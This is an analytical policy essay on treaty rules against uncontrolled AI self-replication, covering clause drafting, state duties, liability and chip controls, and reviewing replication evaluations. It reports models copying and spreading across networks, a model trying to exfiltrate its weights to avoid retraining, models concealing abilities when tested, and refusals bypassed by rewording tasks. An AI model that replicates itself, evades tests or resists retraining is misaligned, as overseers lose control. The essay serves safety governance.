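Deciding what to count is harder when an agent starts sub-agents. An agent with a long contract to check may start twenty sub-agents, each the same model with narrower instructions, and each of these may start more. One set of weights in a server's memory can serve all twenty, so the weights need not move. An engineer might count one copy of the model, while a lawyer might count twenty-one agents. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties every action of an AI to a human principal, from "thick" identification,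 which sorts AI agents into separate and lasting units. Thin identification is probably enough for a rule on replication, because an inspector needs to know whom the sub-agents work for and who can stop them, but does not need to decide whether they are one thing or twenty-one.

The sub-agents also show that approving a task is different from approving copies. The user asked for a check of the contract and may never have heard of sub-agents. If the first agent is allowed to approve the others, only the first agent needs human approval. The clause should name a person who sets the ceiling, and every copy should inherit that ceiling.

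The word "running" keeps a backup outside the clause if it is only a file of weights on a disk. Rules on the security of weights can deal with stored files. But many companies keep a standby system that starts automatically when the main one stops. This is sensible engineering for a bank's chatbot, but when someone is trying to shut down a misbehaving model, every successful shutdown would start another copy. Human approval of the standby system does not prevent this, so the clause has to require that somebody can stop the standby copies as well.

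Suppose researchers in an authorised laboratory test ask a model to copy itself across a closed network. The first version rightly allows this because they have approved the copying. But it fails to cover a copy that leaves the network, because the researchers could say that they had approved replication and merely failed to foresee where it would go. Such accidents are a real possibility. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Approval therefore needs to limit where copies may run as well as how many may be made.

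In the last case, a person launches a worm that contains a model. The phrase "without human approval" doesn't cover this, because a human wrote the worm, released it and wants every copy it makes, so the first version would permit the most dangerous of the five cases. Requiring approval by an "authorised" person helps only if the drafter settles who can authorise, since a government could authorise its own worm. The people whose computers the worm enters have not consented to it.

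Even a properly limited approval can become a formality if a tired engineer clicks "yes" on whatever the agent proposes. One remedy is to hold engineers accountable for the copies they approve, which would probably make them read each request first. In Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the international lawyer Harold Koh suggests that a treaty modelled on the ban on anti-personnel mines would need a "last clear chance" principle, under which the person who gives final approval to an action can be held accountable for its results.

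With these repairs, the clause might read:

> *Illustrative clause, revised:* Each Party shall take all appropriate measures to prevent any AI system within its jurisdiction or control from starting a running copy of itself, exact or modified. This duty does not apply if the owner of the computer concerned has consented and an identified person has approved the copying in advance, within stated limits of number, place and time, and can stop every resulting copy.

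The words "exact or modified" matter because compressing a model changes most of the numbers in its file. Without them, if a system made a compressed version of itself to fit on smaller machines, that version would not count as a copy.

| Case | Must the state prevent it? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service under load | No | The operator set a maximum in advance and can switch the service off |
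| Agent starting sub-agents | Only beyond the approved ceiling | A named person set the ceiling, and all the sub-agents count towards it |
| Backup | Not while it is only stored | A standby copy that starts by itself must also stop on command |
| Authorised laboratory test | Only if copies leave the test machines | The researchers' approval ends at the edge of the test network |
| Worm with a model inside | Yes, whoever launched it | The owners of the infected computers did not consent |

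The repaired clause still has weaknesses. A manufacturer of television boxes could bury consent to unfamiliar software in its terms of use, so a definition of consent would have to exclude that. The condition "can stop every resulting copy" is hard to prove, especially for a system that runs across many servers. The drafter has also changed the subject of the sentence from "no person" to "each Party", which moves the duty from individuals to states.

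### Who has to prevent it

The AI system itself cannot bear the duty. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that law imposes duties on persons, and compares telling AI systems to follow existing law with telling cows to follow it. "AI systems must not replicate" may be a good specification for engineers, but if it were a law, there would be nobody to fine for breaking it. The duty has to fall on developers, the operators of computers or states, and in practice on some combination of them.

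Developers are the natural first choice, because they decide what a model learns and who gets it. A government can require a licence to train or release a capable model, and grant it only if the developer shows that the model is safe. The World Economic Forum council members suggest a "safety case", which in high-risk engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For replication, a developer could argue that the model lacks a skill it would need, or that the controls around it would hold if it tried to replicate. The council members call formal proof the gold standard for software, but a proof that a model will never replicate on the open internet would have to cover the internet too, so a safety case will more often rest on tests and several independent barriers.

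Who judges the argument matters as much as its content. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) complains that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. Its signatories want developers to have to demonstrate to an independent authority that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use only internally. Countries would have few examples of such an authority to copy. Outside the European Union, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction among the twenty they studied that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

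A duty on developers also has limits, because they cannot supervise the people who run a model once its weights are public, and people who steal weights will not apply for a licence. Developers of open-weight models have to prove safety before publication, assuming that users will remove whatever safeguards they can.

Operators of computers have a role where the developer's control ends. Luo (2026) argues that cloud companies and other providers of computing power are well placed to help because they can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access in defined cases. Luo would match their duties to how severe and likely the harm is, what they know of the risk and how much control they have. This works well for a company that rents out ten thousand chips, but it would give almost no duties to the owner of a television box, who knows nothing about the risk and can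 do little except unplug the device. For household devices, it would make more sense to put duties on manufacturers that ship devices without a password, and perhaps on internet providers.

A treaty, however, normally binds states, and companies have no obligations under it until a state passes a law. Luo does not claim that cloud companies themselves have a general duty under international law. The state owes the duty to other states and fulfils it by regulating the companies. If a cloud company in one country ignores a warning and copies spread from its servers, the victims' government complains to the company's government, which must show that it had made a suitable rule and enforced it.

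The agreement should also specify who will look for breaches, a detail that national laws usually omit. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. Only 14 percent of the rest, or about eight prohibitions, identify a monitor other than the regulated party.

### What states already owe one another

Another reason to put the duty on states is that they may already have it under international law. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Such efforts usually rest on a state's duty to prevent harm to others from its territory, which lawyers call due diligence.

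A state's duty to prevent its territory from being used to harm other states predates computers. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the duty through several cases. In the Trail Smelter case, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, a tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause significant injury in another. In the Corfu Channel case, brought after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

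Under these rulings, the duty applies only if the state knows of the danger or can anticipate it, and has the power to do something about it. The Court added in the Corfu Channel case that a danger's presence on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it. The duty is also one of conduct, so a state that has made its best efforts is not in breach even if the harm occurs. In draft articles of 2001, the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops international law, wrote that a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. The repaired clause uses this wording because no government can promise that a copy will never escape.

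If a model escaped from an American laboratory and ran on servers in Brazil, the duty would fall on both governments, but at different times. The United States would have had to take appropriate measures beforehand against a danger it could foresee. Brazil would have to act once it learned of the copies and could have the servers switched off, though hosting the servers would not itself be a breach. If copies ran on household devices in a hundred countries, the duty would have little effect, because hardly any government would know enough or be able to do enough.

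Due diligence is separate from whether the harmful act counts as the state's own. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that when a state organ, such as the army, fields a system, the conduct counts as the state's, whether a person or the system carried out the individual action. The test for attributing the conduct of a private company or criminal group to a state is much stricter. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" and held that financing, equipping and helping to plan an operation were not enough. A government that only subsidises an AI company would therefore not be responsible for the company's runaway model as if the model were its own. For accidents, due diligence is the main legal route left for holding a state responsible.

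Relying on due diligence has several weaknesses. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that international law "arguably" imposes such a duty for AI agents. It notes that states usually answer for foreseeable harms, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. There is no central enforcement, and the UN Security Council is often too divided to act. States also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. In 2021 a UN group of government experts treated it as a voluntary norm that applies only when a state is aware of the wrongful activity or has been notified in good faith, and that does not require states to monitor everything on their networks.

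The objection about foreseeability is getting weaker. The heads of leading AI companies have warned the Security Council in person, and governments recognised the risk of autonomous replication at Seoul in 2024, so no state with a frontier developer can now plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger. But a state that knows models might escape still will not know that one is running on a particular server unless somebody checks.

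Some lawyers would go further and require states to act despite uncertainty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm may be irreversible. They consider it a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that its exact legal meaning is still disputed. They combine it with the right to life to argue that states must regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. A government that doubts the danger will also doubt that it has this obligation, so the argument is probably more useful for persuading governments to negotiate than for winning a case against one.

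A customary duty is attractive because it also binds states that refuse to sign an agreement. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that customary obligations apply to all states, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. According to the University of Auckland's commentary, the United States therefore remains bound by these obligations even after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. If a similar duty covers runaway AI, the United States and China already have it. But the opinion was about climate, and extending its reasoning to AI would take another case or a good deal of state practice.

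The law on due diligence may become clearer before any treaty exists. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, delivered a first report in April 2026. A treaty on replication could still go further than general law by listing the measures that count as appropriate, requiring states to monitor specified computers, and treating a state as having knowledge from the hour it receives another party's notice.

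### A ban, thresholds, a halt or liability

Drafters disagree about how broad the rule should be. Some want to prohibit only replication, some want to limit all dangerous abilities, some want to halt frontier development, and others want to leave the matter to national courts.

A flat ban on uncontrolled replication is simple to explain, does not depend on a disputed measurement of ability, and takes away nothing that a government openly wants. It also fits how states usually begin. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, states started with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk, and the larger system grew from there. But a state could sign a flat ban, take no precautions and still comply until a model escaped. Writing the ban as a duty to take precautions, as in the repaired clause,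 fixes this. It also makes the ban less simple, since the parties then have to agree on what the precautions are.

Under a capability threshold, a developer whose model passes an agreed level of skill would have to stop or add safeguards. Stauffacher (2026) makes the best political case for this in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, arguing that rivals can accept obligations based on what a system can do because these apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. Stauffacher compares the idea with banking after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banks to national supervisors. The idea has some support in the industry. Fauchet reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour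 well enough, and that Sam Altman endorsed the proposal.

It is hard to set a threshold for what the agreement forbids and to keep it current. Fauchet expects any standard to need revision within a year or two. None of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped defines a threshold of ability at which it takes effect, so those countries offer negotiators no examples. Stauffacher would pair a threshold of computing power with demonstrated ability and have the UN's scientific panel review it on a fixed schedule, because computing power becomes a poorer guide as training methods improve. This approach suits frontier models but is incomplete for replication, because a small model that can spread across cheap devices would fall far below any computing threshold meant for the frontier. For replication, a demonstrated ability should be enough to trigger the duty, whatever the model's size.

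Thresholds also raise the question of what poorer countries get in return. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI initiatives, and expects most of the world to reject a binding rule that looks like an attempt by the leaders in AI to stop others from catching up. Under the proposed bargain, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries would accept restrictions in exchange for access, and open models would be one way to provide it. This conflicts with a rule on replication, because publishing the weights gives a replicating system one of the things it needs. Both aims can be met if most open models remain free to share and only those that fail a replication test are restricted. If nearly all useful models come to fail the test, the bargain will be hard to keep because few of them could be shared freely.

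Supporters of a general halt think this precision is misplaced. They argue that nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a system that can escape, so it is safer to stop before that becomes possible than to continue and rely on measurements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require each party to refrain from developing superintelligence and to forbid work that materially advances toward it. It also states that an agreement must prevent accidental creation, which a ban on deliberate projects would not do. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a similar call to suspend frontier AI worldwide.

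A halt would require large sacrifices, and governments would want to know when it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists the benefits states would give up and the sovereignty they would lose, and says that how to end a halt has received little attention. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke proposes a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the other parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

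That is a fair reply to governments that fear a permanent ban, though it requires them to trust an organisation that does not exist yet. A halt on new frontier models would also do nothing about the replication of open-weight models already on people's computers, which others can keep adapting. Finke points out that a cap on computing power for training does not stop progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. A halt would reduce the danger from escaping frontier models, but the parties would still need a rule on replication.

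National liability rules need no treaty, which is a considerable advantage in the present political climate. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* argues that people take more risks when they do not bear the cost, so AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. A company with unlimited liability for an escaped model has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions without waiting for a regulator to list them. Existing American law gives companies only a weak reason to do so. According to Noema, a developer is liable only if it neglected well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. For uncontrolled replication, hardly any well-established precautions exist. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

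English law is no easier for the victim. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues guidance on how English law applies to new technology, published a non-binding statement on accidental AI harms (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to disputes over such harms (*AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*). If an AI worm brought down a Kenyan hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers would have to show which model the worm contained, where the weights came from and what the developer should have done differently, and then sue in a foreign country. If the damage is large enough, the developer will also go bankrupt before it has paid. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the law on liability for cross-border AI harms as underdeveloped,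 and expects uneven national oversight to make such harms more frequent.

An agreement could solve part of this problem. In the 1960s, governments adopted conventions on nuclear accidents that make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance. Under a similar rule for AI, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate, and insurers would start asking developers how they guard their weights. Liability can therefore strengthen a duty to prevent uncontrolled replication, but not when the developer is unknown or the worm's author has no money.

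## Testing whether a model can replicate

A duty that begins once a model can replicate requires a test for that ability. Before releasing a model or using it internally, the developer would give it to a tester. The tester would repeatedly instruct the model to copy itself across a closed network and record how often it succeeded. If the success rate reached an agreed threshold, the state would have to make the developer take stricter precautions, such as limiting the number of copies, tightening security for the weights and not releasing the model publicly. If the rate stayed below the threshold, only the ordinary rules would apply until the next test.

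Researchers have run experiments of this kind since 2023, with success rates from zero to 90 percent. Much of the difference comes from how much the researchers did for the system before it started, so a success rate cited in a treaty means little without a description of the experiment's set-up.

### Copying on a prepared machine

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, a program for running commands on a computer and told them to replicate. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique from a few weeks later, recounts that Meta's model made a running copy of itself on a separate filesystem in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. Neither model was among the strongest at the time,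 and OpenAI and Google had rated this risk as low for their own, better models.

The critique finds gaps in the statistics. The team ran ten trials with each model, so a measured success rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate of 24 to 76 percent, and a measured rate of 90 percent with a true rate of 60 to 98 percent. The trials show that both models could do the task, but they provide little evidence about which was better at it.

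The more important dispute is about the prepared machine. The model's files were already on a computer that the researchers controlled, and nobody tried to stop the copying. Somebody had also set up the machine and asked for the copy, which looks much like the human assistance and approval that the Beijing scientists' red line requires. The Fudan team could reply that nobody helped once a trial had begun, but the sceptics have the stronger argument. Of the four things a replicating system needs, the trials tested only whether it could install a working copy. That result still matters because the weights of an open-weight model are free and a criminal can supply the machine.

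The team's second paper, in March 2025, covered 32 AI systems, of which 11 copied themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. In some cases, a system copied itself without an explicit instruction to do so. The larger sample addressed the complaint that two models were too few, but the tests still used prepared machines.

### Testing the skills one at a time

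RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers all four requirements but tests them separately. Black and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five frontier models on them. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving quickly. The models could rent cloud computers and copy out lightly guarded weights, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

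UK AISI ran its tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and where possible replaced outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers with simulations. This makes the tests safe and easy to repeat, which a treaty would need. It also means a model that fools a simulated payment company may not fool a real one.

The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families. Pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts has a pass@10 of about 50 percent. Two governments could therefore agree on a threshold of "50 percent" while one means pass@10 and the other means single attempts. For replication, pass@10 is probably the right measure, since a system that fails to install itself can usually try again.

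A model that passes every component test may still fail to combine the skills, so a treaty also needs a test of the whole replication sequence.

### The whole sequence on weak targets

Palisade Research, a US non-profit, ran such a test in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, its researchers gave an agent one prompt to break into a named machine, move a model's weights and the surrounding software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions. The researchers built each target with a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have.

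The success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6 percent to 81 percent within a year. The table shows how many runs got past each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Release | Runs | Took over the target | Moved the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
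| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The oldest of the three models already broke into these targets every time, so the improvement came entirely from moving a very large file and getting it to run on another machine. This partly answers the objection that the targets were too weak. Weak targets made the break-in trivial, so the experiment provides little evidence about break-ins, but they don't explain why a newer model was so much better at the later steps. Small samples don't explain it either, because the plausible range is about 2 to 18 percent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6.

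Headlines about the 81 percent figure tend to leave out that Claude was installing Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because Claude's own weights stay with Anthropic. The best result for a model copying its own weights was 33 percent, by a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that runs on a single data-centre chip. A larger Qwen model reached 19 percent.

Under a clause that forbids a system to start a running copy "of itself", Claude could install Qwen across a network and arguably not breach it. Installing another model takes nearly the same skill as self-copying, though, and an escaped agent that cannot take its own weights with it might well use a public model instead. Both the test and the clause should therefore count installing any model that carries on the agent's task as replication.

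Palisade also tested whether a copy could make the next copy. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent at the first machine to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. Multiplying the three gives about one chance in a thousand of an unbroken chain, although Palisade measured each step separately and against different targets. The 27-billion-parameter model completed a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. Each machine had a suitable chip, and the agent always knew the next machine's name. Palisade did not test whether an agent could find such machines on the open internet, which its researchers think is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a test. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar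 attacks than about an uncontrolled AI system acting by itself.

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reported a less tidy and in some ways more realistic test. The worm's developers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Windows computers, Linux servers and small connected devices, with the kinds of flaws found in real company networks. They released an agent running on an open-weight model small enough for one chip, left it alone for seven days and repeated this 15 times. On average, it gained control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, in chains of up to seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

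Most of those 20 copies were incomplete. When an infected machine was too weak to run the model, the worm installed only its own program there and sent its queries to an infected machine with a better chip. A test that counts only full copies of the weights would miss the weaker machines, but anyone trying to shut the worm down would have to clean them too.

### Cheap devices

The four best-known numbers from Anthropic's October 2026 study, by Zhou and Freeman, come from separate experiments, and news reports can easily conflate them. In one experiment, the researchers themselves split the model across 15 television boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. This showed that such hardware can run a useful model, but it did not test whether a model could get onto the hardware by itself.

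In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a second model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. Nolan reports that when earlier copies left notes for later ones, the setup success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent. A test that starts every run from scratch will therefore understate what a spreading system can do after a few generations.

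In the main experiment, the researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the full cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). With only five trials, the true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 96 percent.

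GLM-5.2 did not copy itself here either. It spread a model with 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have ended the outbreak. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman acknowledging this: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Zhou and Freeman base their warning on a forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, which a group of cheap devices could hold, will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That date is less than four weeks away. They call the forecast a rough estimate, and it predicts success only in their simplified test. Replicating on devices in people's homes would be harder.

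Critics objected to the missing logins, and Gregory Kurtzer also objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents and that the prompts told them to spread. The complaint about instructions counts against the idea that AI systems are about to escape on their own, but not against the possibility of deliberate release, where somebody gives the instruction. The missing logins are a fairer complaint, and the study treats its result as an upper bound for that reason. But real devices of this type are often poorly protected. 华尔街见闻 mentions Kimwolf, a network of devices hijacked by ordinary malware without any help from a language model. At its peak it included more than two million devices, most of them cheap television boxes and routers.

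Newer open-weight models are also better at the step that the experiment skipped. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), another Anthropic study, found that the successor to GLM-5.2 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed the model and rated it very capable in this area. Neither assessment tested whether the model can replicate, and somebody should test this because anyone can now download it.

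### Thresholds that companies have dropped

Companies promised at Seoul to set their own limits, and the large developers have safety frameworks that state which abilities call for which safeguards. The three best-known frameworks all used to include a replication threshold.

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, made autonomous replication one of the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. In its March 2024 report on the Claude 3 models, the company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set the warning level at passing half the tasks. The second version of the framework, in October 2024, reduced the threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing but does not by itself require the stricter safeguards. The third version, in 2026, removed replication from the thresholds for those safeguards, according to Palisade's researchers.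 They also report that the second version of OpenAI's framework, in 2025, moved replication from the risks the company tracks to a research category, so a result there no longer delays a release.

Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 had the clearest definition of the three. Its threshold was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The revision of February 2025 dropped this threshold and added levels for a model's ability to work out its own situation and get around basic oversight. These abilities are relevant to loss of control, but not specifically to copying.

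There are defensible reasons for these changes. Anthropic already applies its stricter safeguards to its strongest models because of the risk from biological weapons, so a replication trigger would have added little for those models. A company may also think that the ability to automate AI research is more dangerous than the ability to replicate and involves most of the same skills. But companies weakened or removed the replication threshold during the two years in which the measured ability rose fastest. A treaty that defers to company frameworks would now have no threshold to enforce, so governments would have to write one themselves.

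### Choosing a pass mark

A test can produce a false pass, which clears a model that can replicate, or a false alarm, which leads to strict precautions for a model that cannot. Lowering the threshold for treating a model as able to replicate produces more false alarms and raising it produces more false passes, so the right threshold depends on how serious each error is.

Let *q* be the probability, given the test result, that the model can replicate outside the laboratory. Let *L* be the harm that precautions would prevent if it can, and *C* the cost of imposing them if it cannot. Precautions are worth having when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as

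*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that unnecessary precautions cost $50 million in delay and lost sales, and that precautions on a dangerous model prevent $5 billion of damage. Precautions are then worthwhile as soon as *q* exceeds 1 percent. If the developer instead keeps the weights to itself, it can withdraw the model next month if the test turns out to be wrong. Early precautions might then prevent only $200 million of damage, which raises the break-even probability to 20 percent. The same score can therefore justify restrictions on publishing a model's weights but none on offering the model over the internet. A treaty with a single pass mark would be too strict for one form of release or too lax for the other.

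False alarms also cause political problems. If a country's harmless models keep failing the test, its government will suspect that rivals designed the test to fail them. Poorer countries would lose open models they had been promised. Even a good test will produce many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. If 10 of the 200 new models in a year can replicate, a test that catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and miss one dangerous model.

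Doctors deal with this problem by following a cheap screening test with a more careful one, and the same would work here. The first stage could be much like Palisade's test, with deliberately weak targets. A model that cannot copy itself there is unlikely to manage it against real defences, but success there is weaker evidence that it could. Several of the models that Palisade tested in early 2026, including small ones already on people's computers, would copy themselves in this first stage. They would go on to a harder stage, on a varied and defended network where nobody tells the agent which machine to attack. Permanent duties would apply only if a model also copied itself there. If testing comes before release, the developer could keep the weights private until the second stage is finished.

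The screening stage needs far more runs than researchers have used so far. When a model succeeds in none of *n* runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed all 47 of its runs with Palisade, so its true rate could still be 6 percent, which is what Claude Opus 4 scored. At that rate, a system that can keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent would take 300 runs without a success. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, and two H100 chips cost $5 to $8 an hour, so 300 runs would need at most about $2,400 of chip time, plus the cost of running the tested model. Making the tests more realistic would cost much more.

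The treaty would also have to specify what the tester may add to the model. Earlier evaluators had judged models that run on a single chip too weak to pose much danger in this area. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* attributes its different result largely to better scaffolding, which broke the work into phases and supplied technical facts that a small model doesn't know. People will write better scaffolding after the test, so the tester should use the best available, set the threshold with some margin, and test again at fixed intervals even if the model has not changed.

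Refusals are a related problem. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Palisade left those runs out and reported a 33 percent success rate, but counting them as failures gives 15 percent. Leaving them out is right for a treaty, because users can train refusals out of an open-weight model, and Palisade found that rewording the task as a security exercise was sometimes enough to avoid them. A developer that relies on refusals to keep a closed model safe can make that claim in its safety case, where an inspector can examine it separately.

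Even with all this settled, people will disagree about results close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerned AI research, not replication, and the two organisations are on good terms. The United States and China would read each other's results with less goodwill. A numerical threshold, with the number of runs and the counting method fixed in advance, leaves them less to argue about than one defined in words, although it may fit the danger less well.

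### When the model recognises the test

This arithmetic assumes that the model tries. A model that recognises a test might hold back, either because it has learned that success leads to restrictions or because it behaves better when it expects to be watched. Extra runs do not help against this. If a capable model hides its ability half the time, and the test misses 10 percent of capable models that do try, the overall miss rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent.

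How a model reads its situation affects what it does. In Palisade's experiments, the same Qwen model refused 62 percent of the time at the first target, never at the second, and 78 percent of the time at the third. A model that believes it is in a test may also be less restrained than usual. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had told models in a security evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the internet connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A model's test score may therefore show what it can do but not what it would do elsewhere.

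This problem is worst for researchers who study whether models replicate without being told to. Palisade's survey of earlier work mentions a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In another experiment, from 2024, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. However, the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though success on its replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. This is mildly reassuring, though it is not certain that the models were unaware they were being tested.

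A treaty should therefore never release a developer from a duty because its model behaved well in a test. The model's ability to replicate should trigger the precautions. A high score is solid evidence of that ability, because a model cannot fake a working copy on another machine. A low score is weaker evidence, since it may result from inability, poor scaffolding or concealment. It should count only for a limited time, and only if the tester has made a serious attempt to bring out hidden ability.

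One way to do that is to train the model on examples of the task before testing it. In experiments in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues hid a model's abilities behind a password and found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored them. The tester would need permission to train the model, which is more access than most developers give outsiders, and somebody would still have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The tester can also present the same task as an exercise, as ordinary work and with no explanation. If the success rate varies a lot between these versions, the highest rate is the one to use.

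Another way to keep a model from recognising a test is to make the test look real, but that can make it less safe. Simulated payment companies and made-up machine names could reveal the test to the model, while real services expose it to doing real damage. The University of Toronto team ran its worm in a closed virtual network, strictly controlled the traffic, and built limits on spreading into the worm itself. A treaty that obliges dozens of laboratories to test for replication should require at least these precautions, and should have someone other than the laboratory check that the network is closed before each run.

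## Controlling the chips on which copies could run

Precautions for a model that can replicate may fail, so many proposals would also control the machines on which its copies could run. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them almost for free, but making more chips requires a factory. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that companies outside China buy. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A rule binding these firms would cover most of the world's supply. China has its own chip designers and factories, so Beijing would have to impose the same rule on them.

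Chips are also easier to count than most things a treaty might restrict. They carry serial numbers, a single one can cost $30,000, and a large site draws as much electricity as a town. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It relies on counting chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Counting works less well for preventing replication, because inspectors who reliably find ten thousand chips in one building can still miss the hundred or so that hold a copy of a frontier model.

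### Registering chips at sale

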